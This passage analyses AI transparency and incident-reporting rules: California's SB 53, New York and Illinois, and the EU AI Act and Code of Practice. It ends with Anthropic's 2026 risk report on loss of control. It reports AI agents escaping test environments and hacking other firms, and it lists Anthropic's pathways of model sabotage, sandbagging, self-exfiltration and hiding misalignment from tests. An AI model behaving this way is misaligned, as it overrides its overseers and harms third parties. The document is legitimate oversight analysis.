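Both kinds of document are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request records that the state holds. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that the documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to keep a report confidential until the weakness it describes is fixed, but a weaker reason to keep it confidential afterwards, as the exemption does by having no end date. In coordinated disclosure of software flaws, by contrast,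 the secrecy is temporary.

The state's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The text does not give the same permission for the summaries on internal use, and within the office only staff with a specific need may see them. Other developers are not among the listed recipients, unlike in the scheme of Kolt and colleagues.

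### The redaction rule

Under SB 53, readers should be able to tell when something is missing from a published document, a point the Seoul companies left open. A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

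Suppose a developer's report on a new model describes a method that defeats one of the model's filters. The developer could replace that description with a note that it had withheld details of a safeguard's weakness for cybersecurity reasons. Readers would not learn the method, but they would know that the weakness existed and could ask when the company expected to fix it. In a rare case even the note might reveal too much, and the developer could then make it vaguer.

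SB 53's requirement that redactions be "necessary" is stricter than any wording in the safety exception agreed at Seoul. But the law lacks the balancing test that companies accepted there for commercial secrets, so a developer can withhold a trade secret however useful it would be to the public. No official approves redactions or routinely compares the redacted and full versions. The developer must keep the full text for five years, which helps an investigator who already has grounds to demand it, but the law does not require the developer to send it to anyone.

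Companies can avoid the redaction rule much more easily through summaries. A large developer has to publish only summaries of its risk assessments, which necessarily leave things out. If the company never puts the paragraph about the filter into the report, it has redacted nothing and does not have to describe or justify the omission. Leaving out an important result might still break the ban on misleading statements, but somebody would first have to find out about the result.

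### What counts as a critical safety incident

The duty to report incidents depends on a definition with four parts. The table gives an example of what each leaves out.

| Kind of incident | What makes it reportable | Example that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft | Someone dies or is injured as a result | A foreign intelligence service copies the weights and nobody is hurt |
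| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | Harm on the scale in the definition of catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack that costs $900 million |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | It causes death or bodily injury | An agent leaves its test environment and breaks into another company |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit it, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A model hides its actions in a test meant to provoke hiding |

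Under this definition, a developer need not report stolen weights until somebody has been hurt. This is surprising, because thieves could remove the model's safeguards and use it indefinitely, and the theft is the last point at which a warning would help. The California law's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition, which also covers weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property. But that definition only helps determine which employees are protected and does not extend the company's duty to report.

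Only the fourth kind could cover a near miss, because the others require actual harm. Its conditions are hard to meet. A model that escapes through an unguarded network connection may not have deceived anyone, and a developer can argue in good faith about whether a particular deception "materially" increased the risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception is sensible, since developers run such tests all the time and would otherwise overwhelm the state with reports. But it leaves unclear whether a developer must report a model that deceives its overseers during a test of something else.

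In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face during testing. As far as is publicly known, the attack caused no death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so it would be reportable only under the fourth heading, if at all. Newsom evidently thought the definition too narrow, because in September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", a phrase that CalMatters connects to the recent hackings.

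### False statements, penalties and whistleblowers

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincere belief alone is no defence. The ban extends beyond the documents that SB 53 requires, and would seem to cover blog posts and interviews.

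Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow their frameworks. One maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The total a company could owe depends on how a court would count violations. An unreported incident might count as one violation, or as one for each day of delay. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

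Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. Private parties cannot sue over non-compliance, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

Whistleblowers matter more under SB 53 than under a law with inspections, because an employee may be the only person who can tell the state what a summary left out. The law bars a developer from punishing employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. This protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a person with the relevant authority inside the company, but not to the press. If such an employee sues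 and shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. An engineer who notices a danger but doesn't work on safety risks has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

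From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report annually to the Legislature and the Governor, giving anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. These annual reports will give the public its first official view of the confidential material. There are so few frontier developers that it will be hard to include specifics without identifying the company. Readers will also be able to conclude little from a low count, because the definition of an incident excludes so much. The first report could be nearly empty even though it covers the year in which several developers' agents broke into other organisations' systems.

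### Enforcement in the first year

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards for such models against the model itself misbehaving, for example by acting deceptively. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models with both high cyber capability and the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It said it was confident that it complied with the law.

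The dispute shows that a company's compliance can depend on the wording of a framework the company writes itself. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might not protect it, because the good-faith exception covers statements and not the duty to follow the framework. But the Midas Project could not take the question to court, and a company can avoid the same dispute in future by rewriting the sentence.

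California has since sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance, without seeking SB 53's own penalty. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. This is the first state lawsuit over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as court orders controlling OpenAI's future conduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

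Those orders may explain the choice, because SB 53 provides for a fine after a violation but does not mention court orders requiring a developer to test its models more safely. The unfair competition law also covers misleading business statements in general, so the state does not have to show that a statement concerned a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Bonta's most important allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK stresses that these are losses of control the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Because SB 53 reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had reported any of them to the Office of Emergency Services,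 or whether it was obliged to.

The California Attorney General complains that even subpoenas have produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications that describe selected incidents in general terms. OpenAI told NPR that the suit singles it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to. No court has yet ruled on either side's claims.

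Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had tried to get around the lack of a private right to sue. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. The groups are asking for court orders rather than money. If judges accept such cases, courts could become a forum in Bovens's sense for conduct that SB 53 leaves to the Attorney General alone.

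### How much verifying is there in "trust but verify"?

Supporters of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify", an idea that goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request. The fullest recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They argue that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes so fast. Regulating early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies verify their claims.

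There is a good argument for starting with disclosure. When the Legislature passed the law in 2025, no state agency could have written sound thresholds for biological or cyber capabilities, and a detailed rule from that year might already be out of date. Frameworks that cover the same ten topics are easier to compare than those the companies wrote after the Seoul summit. A legal duty to follow the frameworks also gives outsiders a basis for holding a company to its own, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

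The second half of the slogan is harder to find in the text of SB 53. The law does not let the Office of Emergency Services test a model, enter a company's premises or demand the unredacted version of a document. The office receives summaries written by the companies it is supposed to check. The Attorney General can investigate and sue, but first needs a reason to suspect wrongdoing, which may depend on a whistleblower, a victim or a journalist. Singer and colleagues, who see SB 53 as a first step, write that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

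Their report also shows how small this field is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, co-led the group behind the 2025 report and now works for Anthropic. Another contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its arguments wrong. Still, more assessments from people with no connection to the law's origins or the companies it covers would be reassuring.

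California may have been right to pass SB 53 even if the law would be too weak as a federal standard. A federal version would benefit companies, which would face one set of forms instead of several, and people in states without such a law, who would gain some protection. SB 53 already allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute if it is at least substantially equivalent, even if the reports then go only to the federal government.

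A national law tends to become a ceiling on what states can require. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, it would lock in a definition of an incident that omits stolen weights and most losses of control, and it would block independent audits of the kind Illinois has adopted. California saw within a year that its incident definition was too narrow and can correct it at the next session. Congress can amend its own laws too, but it rarely moves that fast. SB 53 would make a reasonable national minimum if states remained free to ask for more, but as the only rule in the country it would do little to ensure that anyone checked on developers.

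### What New York and Illinois do differently

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a new oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

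A 72-hour report will contain less than one written after two weeks, and some of it will turn out to be wrong, but it will reach the state while other companies might still be able to protect themselves. A developer that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline, so California's 15-day limit may soon matter little for incidents that both laws cover.

New York also requires developers to register, starting in November 2026. California has no register, so its officials have to use revenue and training computation to work out which companies the law covers, and developers do not always publish how much computation they used. With a register, officials can at least see which companies have never reported anything and ask them why.

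Illinois's law, SB 315, adds an annual independent audit of large developers from 2028. Under SB 53, a company could describe its use of third parties by saying it uses none, whereas an audit requires an outsider to examine its records every year. How much this helps people outside the state government depends on what the auditor may publish and whether the company can edit it. No company had ruled out such editing in its voluntary framework.

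### California's audit laws and the proposals of November 2026

California has begun to add the checks that SB 53 lacks. In autumn 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws, described briefly in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. On this description, the two laws cover who is fit to carry out an audit, while a requirement for frontier developers to undergo one is still only a proposal.

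That proposal is part of a set of recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. They are not law and would need legislation (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). California currently cannot shut down a model at once in the way they describe. The table compares the main proposals with SB 53 and also draws on Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

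| Subject | SB 53 now | Proposed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline for all |
| Outside checks | The developer describes how it uses third parties | Mandatory testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Auditors' findings | No required audit | Unredacted findings go to state regulators |
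| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent physical danger | 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on these risks | Contractors and former employees as well |
| AI used to develop AI | No separate disclosure | Disclosure of the computing resources used, and a state power to impose limits |
| Emergencies | No shutdown power | An immediate shutdown order, subject to court review |

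The item on auditors' findings is the most significant for partial disclosure. At present, a Californian developer decides what goes into the summary that the state sees. Under the proposal, a licensed organisation with sufficient access to the models would report directly to the state, and the developer could not remove anything first. The public would still not see the hazardous details, but someone other than the developer would know them.

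This only works if the auditors are independent, but companies that pay for audits can choose a lenient auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The expert group suggested letting the state revoke the licence of an auditor that is not independent or competent enough. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the group also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Assignment would remove most of the commercial pressure, but the state would need enough expertise to match auditors with models, and there may be too few qualified organisations to give it much choice.

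The proposals have some political support. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly with the Legislature on full incident reporting and shutdown authority. Anthropic, where Cuéllar is now chief global affairs officer, welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse the package as a whole. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

According to UA.News, a shutdown order would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but it would stay in force while the court decides. Officials could hardly gather the required evidence under the present reporting rules, because a report that arrives two weeks after an incident would come too late for an emergency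 order, and SB 53 does not require reports for most losses of control.

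## The European Union: full reports to the regulator, summaries to the public

The European Union has a regulator that receives detailed, unredacted reports on how developers test their most capable models and can order changes. The public receives much less information. California is still only considering such a regulator. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, covers any company (a "provider") that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later and does so through its AI Office.

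### What Article 55 requires, and of whom

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

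The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It has no revenue test, so a small laboratory with a very capable model has the same basic duties as Google. It also sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of damage for the risks it covers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks that providers of these models must address, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

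Article 55 gives providers four duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise while the model is still in development;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack and theft.

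The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers two details that the article leaves out, namely what a risk assessment should contain and how many days count as undue delay. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, though the Act binds providers whether or not they sign. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other providers have to show it some other way.

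The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarizes the chapter's ten commitments, three of which require documents for the AI Office: a safety framework, a report on each model and reports on serious incidents.

The framework explains how the company manages systemic risk across its models. It must define tiers of risk, specify which safeguards the company would need at each tier, and justify the criteria for calling a risk acceptable. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. California requires no such forecast. A forecast helps a regulator that needs time to prepare, and is of almost no use to an attacker. The company must reassess its framework at least every 12 months after release, and the assessment must cover any times the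 company did not follow the framework and explain why.

### One model report, from drafting to publication

Suppose a signatory plans to put a new model on the EU market on 1 June 2027. It must notify the Commission once it knows that the model will be among the most advanced. It must then finalise its framework within four weeks, and no later than 18 May, two weeks before the release. Before 1 June it must also identify the model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

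The company records all this in a Safety and Security Model Report. The table compares the full report's contents with the minimum a published summary must contain.

| Part of the report | What the AI Office receives | What a published summary must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Capabilities, training method and data, expected uses, system prompt | Nothing specific |
| Reasons for release | A detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which it would fail | Nothing specific |
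| Risk assessment | All relevant test results, the methods, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs per evaluation | A high-level description of the results |
| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure, and the limitations of the safety measures | A high-level description |
| Outside evaluation | Available reports by evaluators, or a justification for having none | Nothing specific |
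| Plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months | Nothing specific |

The requirement for random samples is small but could matter a good deal. A company can describe a test result in flattering terms, but it cannot choose which five transcripts the regulator reads, and the AI Office can ask for more. It is also valuable for the regulator to know when the argument for release would fail. If the company writes that the risk is acceptable because a filter blocks almost all requests for help with pathogens, and someone later defeats the filter, the AI Office can ask why the model is still on sale.

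Outside evaluators may send details of their access and resources straight to the AI Office instead of through the company. The company must include the evaluators' available reports in a way that lets the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. Existing confidentiality agreements still apply, so evaluators do not gain a right to publish. These provisions still give them more than any of the companies in the SaferAI study had promised.

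The AI Office must receive the report by 1 June, the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. An American company might therefore have to remove details of a weapons test that the US government had classified. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the report can arrive up to 15 business days late, on 22 June, but the company must promptly send an interim report with its reasons for release and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The full test results may then reach the regulator three weeks after customers start using the model. The Code does not require the AI Office's approval before release.

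The company then has to send an updated report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed. It must also update the report if a serious incident or near miss materially undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable.

Measure 10.2 separately requires the company to publish summaries of its framework and model reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The company makes the initial judgement about what is necessary. The better reading is that the developer of a new frontier model would almost always have to publish something, because outside researchers and companies that build on the model also help to assess and mitigate risks, and they need information to do so. On a narrower reading, a summary would rarely be necessary, because the AI Office already has the full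 report. Measure 10.2 also waives publication for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, under criteria set out in the Code.

The company may remove material from the published version "to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations" or "to protect sensitive commercial information". The Code does not require it to weigh commercial sensitivity against the public benefit, as the companies had agreed to do at Seoul. The Code also sets no publication date and, unlike California's redaction rule, does not require the company to mark or justify what it removed.

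### Who signed, and what they have published

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Neither Meta nor any of the well-known Chinese developers is on the list. These companies still have to comply with Article 55 if they put a model with systemic risk on the EU market, but they have not promised to send the AI Office a model report in this format.

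The Commission's page lists the signatories but does not collect their summaries, so readers have to search each company's website. Seven signatories of the safety chapter (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) had already published the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, and those documents can largely serve as the framework summary. Mistral AI signed the Code but was still on the researchers' list of companies without a published framework in 2026. This is awkward for Europe's best-known developer but not necessarily a breach, because the publication requirement has conditions.

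The closest public equivalent to a model report is the system card. Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards with their major models, often in much more detail than Measure 10.2 requires. But the Code does not require a company to say whether a document is the summary of its model report. A reader of a system card cannot tell whether the AI Office received twenty more pages on the same tests or several hundred.

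### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code bases the deadline for a first incident report on the type of harm. The time limit runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. Reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
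| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A plausible reason for treating a power cut as more urgent than a death is that disruption and cyberattacks can spread while the authorities wait, whereas it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. The theft of weights is reportable in the EU even if nobody is hurt, unlike in California.

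The first report must describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report analysing the causes within 60 days. To encourage candour, the Code notes that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

However, the Act's definition of a serious incident covers only death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and infringements of fundamental rights law. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, but it also states that the Act's definitions prevail. A company could therefore argue that an agent caused no "serious incident" in the legal sense if it broke into somebody else's server but did little damage. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident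 Reporting*, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had sent no official report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The AI Office may have learned everything it needed through informal contact, but such contact does not trigger the updates and final report that the Code prescribes.

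### Confidentiality, and the case for telling the regulator more

Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who applies it, including the Commission and national authorities, to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets in particular, and requires the authorities to protect the information they hold from cyberattack. People can still request the reports under the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It would probably refuse a journalist's request for a full model report.

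The argument for trusted recipients made about Seoul is stronger here than under any of the voluntary schemes. The AI Office can read several companies' reports side by side, which no member of the public can do. It could notice that two laboratories rely on the same fragile safeguard, or that one company's biology test is much easier than another's. It also has the power to act on what it notices, so the arrangement satisfies Bovens's conditions for accountability.

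This arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to judge the AI Office. They can't easily tell whether it has studied a report and found nothing wrong or hasn't had time to read it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A regulator might also hold back for political reasons. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. If that pressure led the Commission to drop a concern, outsiders couldn't learn this from the file, which is confidential.

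The Act provides a partial check through the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called for external oversight of developers after the Bletchley summit. The panel can use its expertise to press the AI Office, but its members are also bound by confidentiality. The European Parliament can question the Commission too, but its members would need to know what to ask about.

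The AI Office could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing, for each model, whether the report arrived on time and was complete, whether an outside evaluator took part, and whether the office had asked for changes. None of this would help an attacker, and it would let the public see whether the regulator was doing its job.

### Powers and information requests since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents and access to models for its own evaluations. It can also order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 101; WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far more than California's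 maximum for a violation.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office had held such dialogues with providers for a year before enforcement began. They take place in private, but they may well have improved safety practices, since engineers can discuss unfinished tests more freely than lawyers can answer a formal demand.

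The first formal requests for information followed within weeks, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Another legal commentary gives 29 August, but the press had reported the requests by the 26th. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission enclosed guidance with the requests on how to do an external evaluation.

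According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission's safety questions covered how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. A good model report should already cover these matters, so either the reports left gaps or some recipients had not sent any. The second is possible because the requests also went to companies outside the Code.

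The legal force of the requests is less clear. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls such requests legally binding, but explains that in the parallel procedure for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is wrong or misleading. Euractiv reports that the companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission would have to send a second request before it could fine them for not answering.

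The agent breaches then led the AI Office to ask about specific incidents. In November, Virkkunen said the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions the previous Friday. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the breaches to October, so there may have been more than one round.

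In December, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a violation or a fine.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

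Formal proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers breaches that happened in internal tests. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute that the Act covers these breaches. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that a Commission official disagrees and thinks the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

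The official's view seems to fit the purpose of Article 55 better, since the article expressly covers systemic risks from development. An agent that attacks a real company's servers is also acting outside the laboratory, whatever its developer intended. Signatories have weaker grounds to object than other companies, because they accepted in the Code that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Still, the exemption is in the law, and a court could give it more weight than a voluntary code.

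Even if the Commission wins this argument, a company could use a powerful model internally for months without sending a model report, because the report isn't due until the model goes on the market. California's law is better on this point because it requires regular summaries on internal use. The AI Office might learn something from the reports on models already on sale, which must describe how the company uses them to develop other models and what it plans for the next six months.

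### What the Commission itself publishes

The Commission publishes the Code, the list of signatories, guidelines for providers and enforcement announcements. The Act also requires it to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires it to publish the number of incidents reported, the names of companies that missed deadlines or the conclusions it draws from model reports. The EU would lose little by publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents, as California must from 2027.

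The Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 companies but did not name them. Virkkunen then named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in an October interview and mentioned several Chinese firms, as dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) reports. Withholding a name can be fair to a company that has done nothing wrong, but withholding the number of incident reports is harder to justify because the number would identify nobody.

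In November the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose members represent commercial and non-commercial interests, on its enforcement work and on incidents (Uuk, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which describes the meeting, also reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. People who work with a provider can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer through another channel. The AI Office treats these reports and complaints as confidential.

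Draft procedural rules would also limit access in formal cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a company under investigation could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers, which would help protect other companies' secrets. Each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. This would prevent a company from simply waiting for a case to expire, but the public might not learn the outcome for most of a decade.

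The Commission has been fairly open about the limits of its knowledge. In July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the hacking incidents before these became public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). By November, Virkkunen was telling journalists that the companies did file reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. She said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

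## Developers' reports on loss-of-control risk: Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the American and European rules, the public receives at most a summary of a developer's argument that its models will stay under control. Anthropic publishes most of its argument. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 24 February 2026 and introduced risk reports. These cover the company's models together, including those unavailable to customers. In the first report, published that month, Anthropic assessed several kinds of catastrophic risk, considering both its models' capabilities and their safeguards.

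Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. It is the more useful report to follow because in it Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk. OpenAI reports mainly when it releases a model, and its documents are harder to compare over time.

### The argument of the August 2026 report

Anthropic considers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The first is closest to loss of control. The company worries that a model with extensive access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely.

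It lists eight ways this could happen, excluding sloppy code and honest mistakes. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, or sabotage a particular piece of it. It could plant code or training data that helps later models misbehave. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine another AI developer or a major government.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. It starts from a formula for each kind of misalignment:

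expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of that harm nobody prevents

Anthropic applies this to misalignment it already knows about, to unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations ("pervasive"), and to unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). It never puts precise numbers on the terms. The main claims are these:

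1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence.
2. Known misbehaviour is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, because the models mostly misbehave while trying to complete a task.
3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, because testing or everyday use would have exposed it.
4. The expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
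5. Anthropic would probably stop harm from known or context-dependent misalignment before it became catastrophic. For pervasive misalignment it says only "somewhat likely".

Almost all of Anthropic's argument depends on its first claim, that its models cannot hide severe misalignment. If that claim is false, the fact that Anthropic has seen no such misalignment is not reassuring, and the company acknowledges that several of its other claims would also fail. Its evidence is that the models perform poorly when tested on reasoning without writing it down and on concealing what they are doing. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model good at concealment might also recognise these tests.

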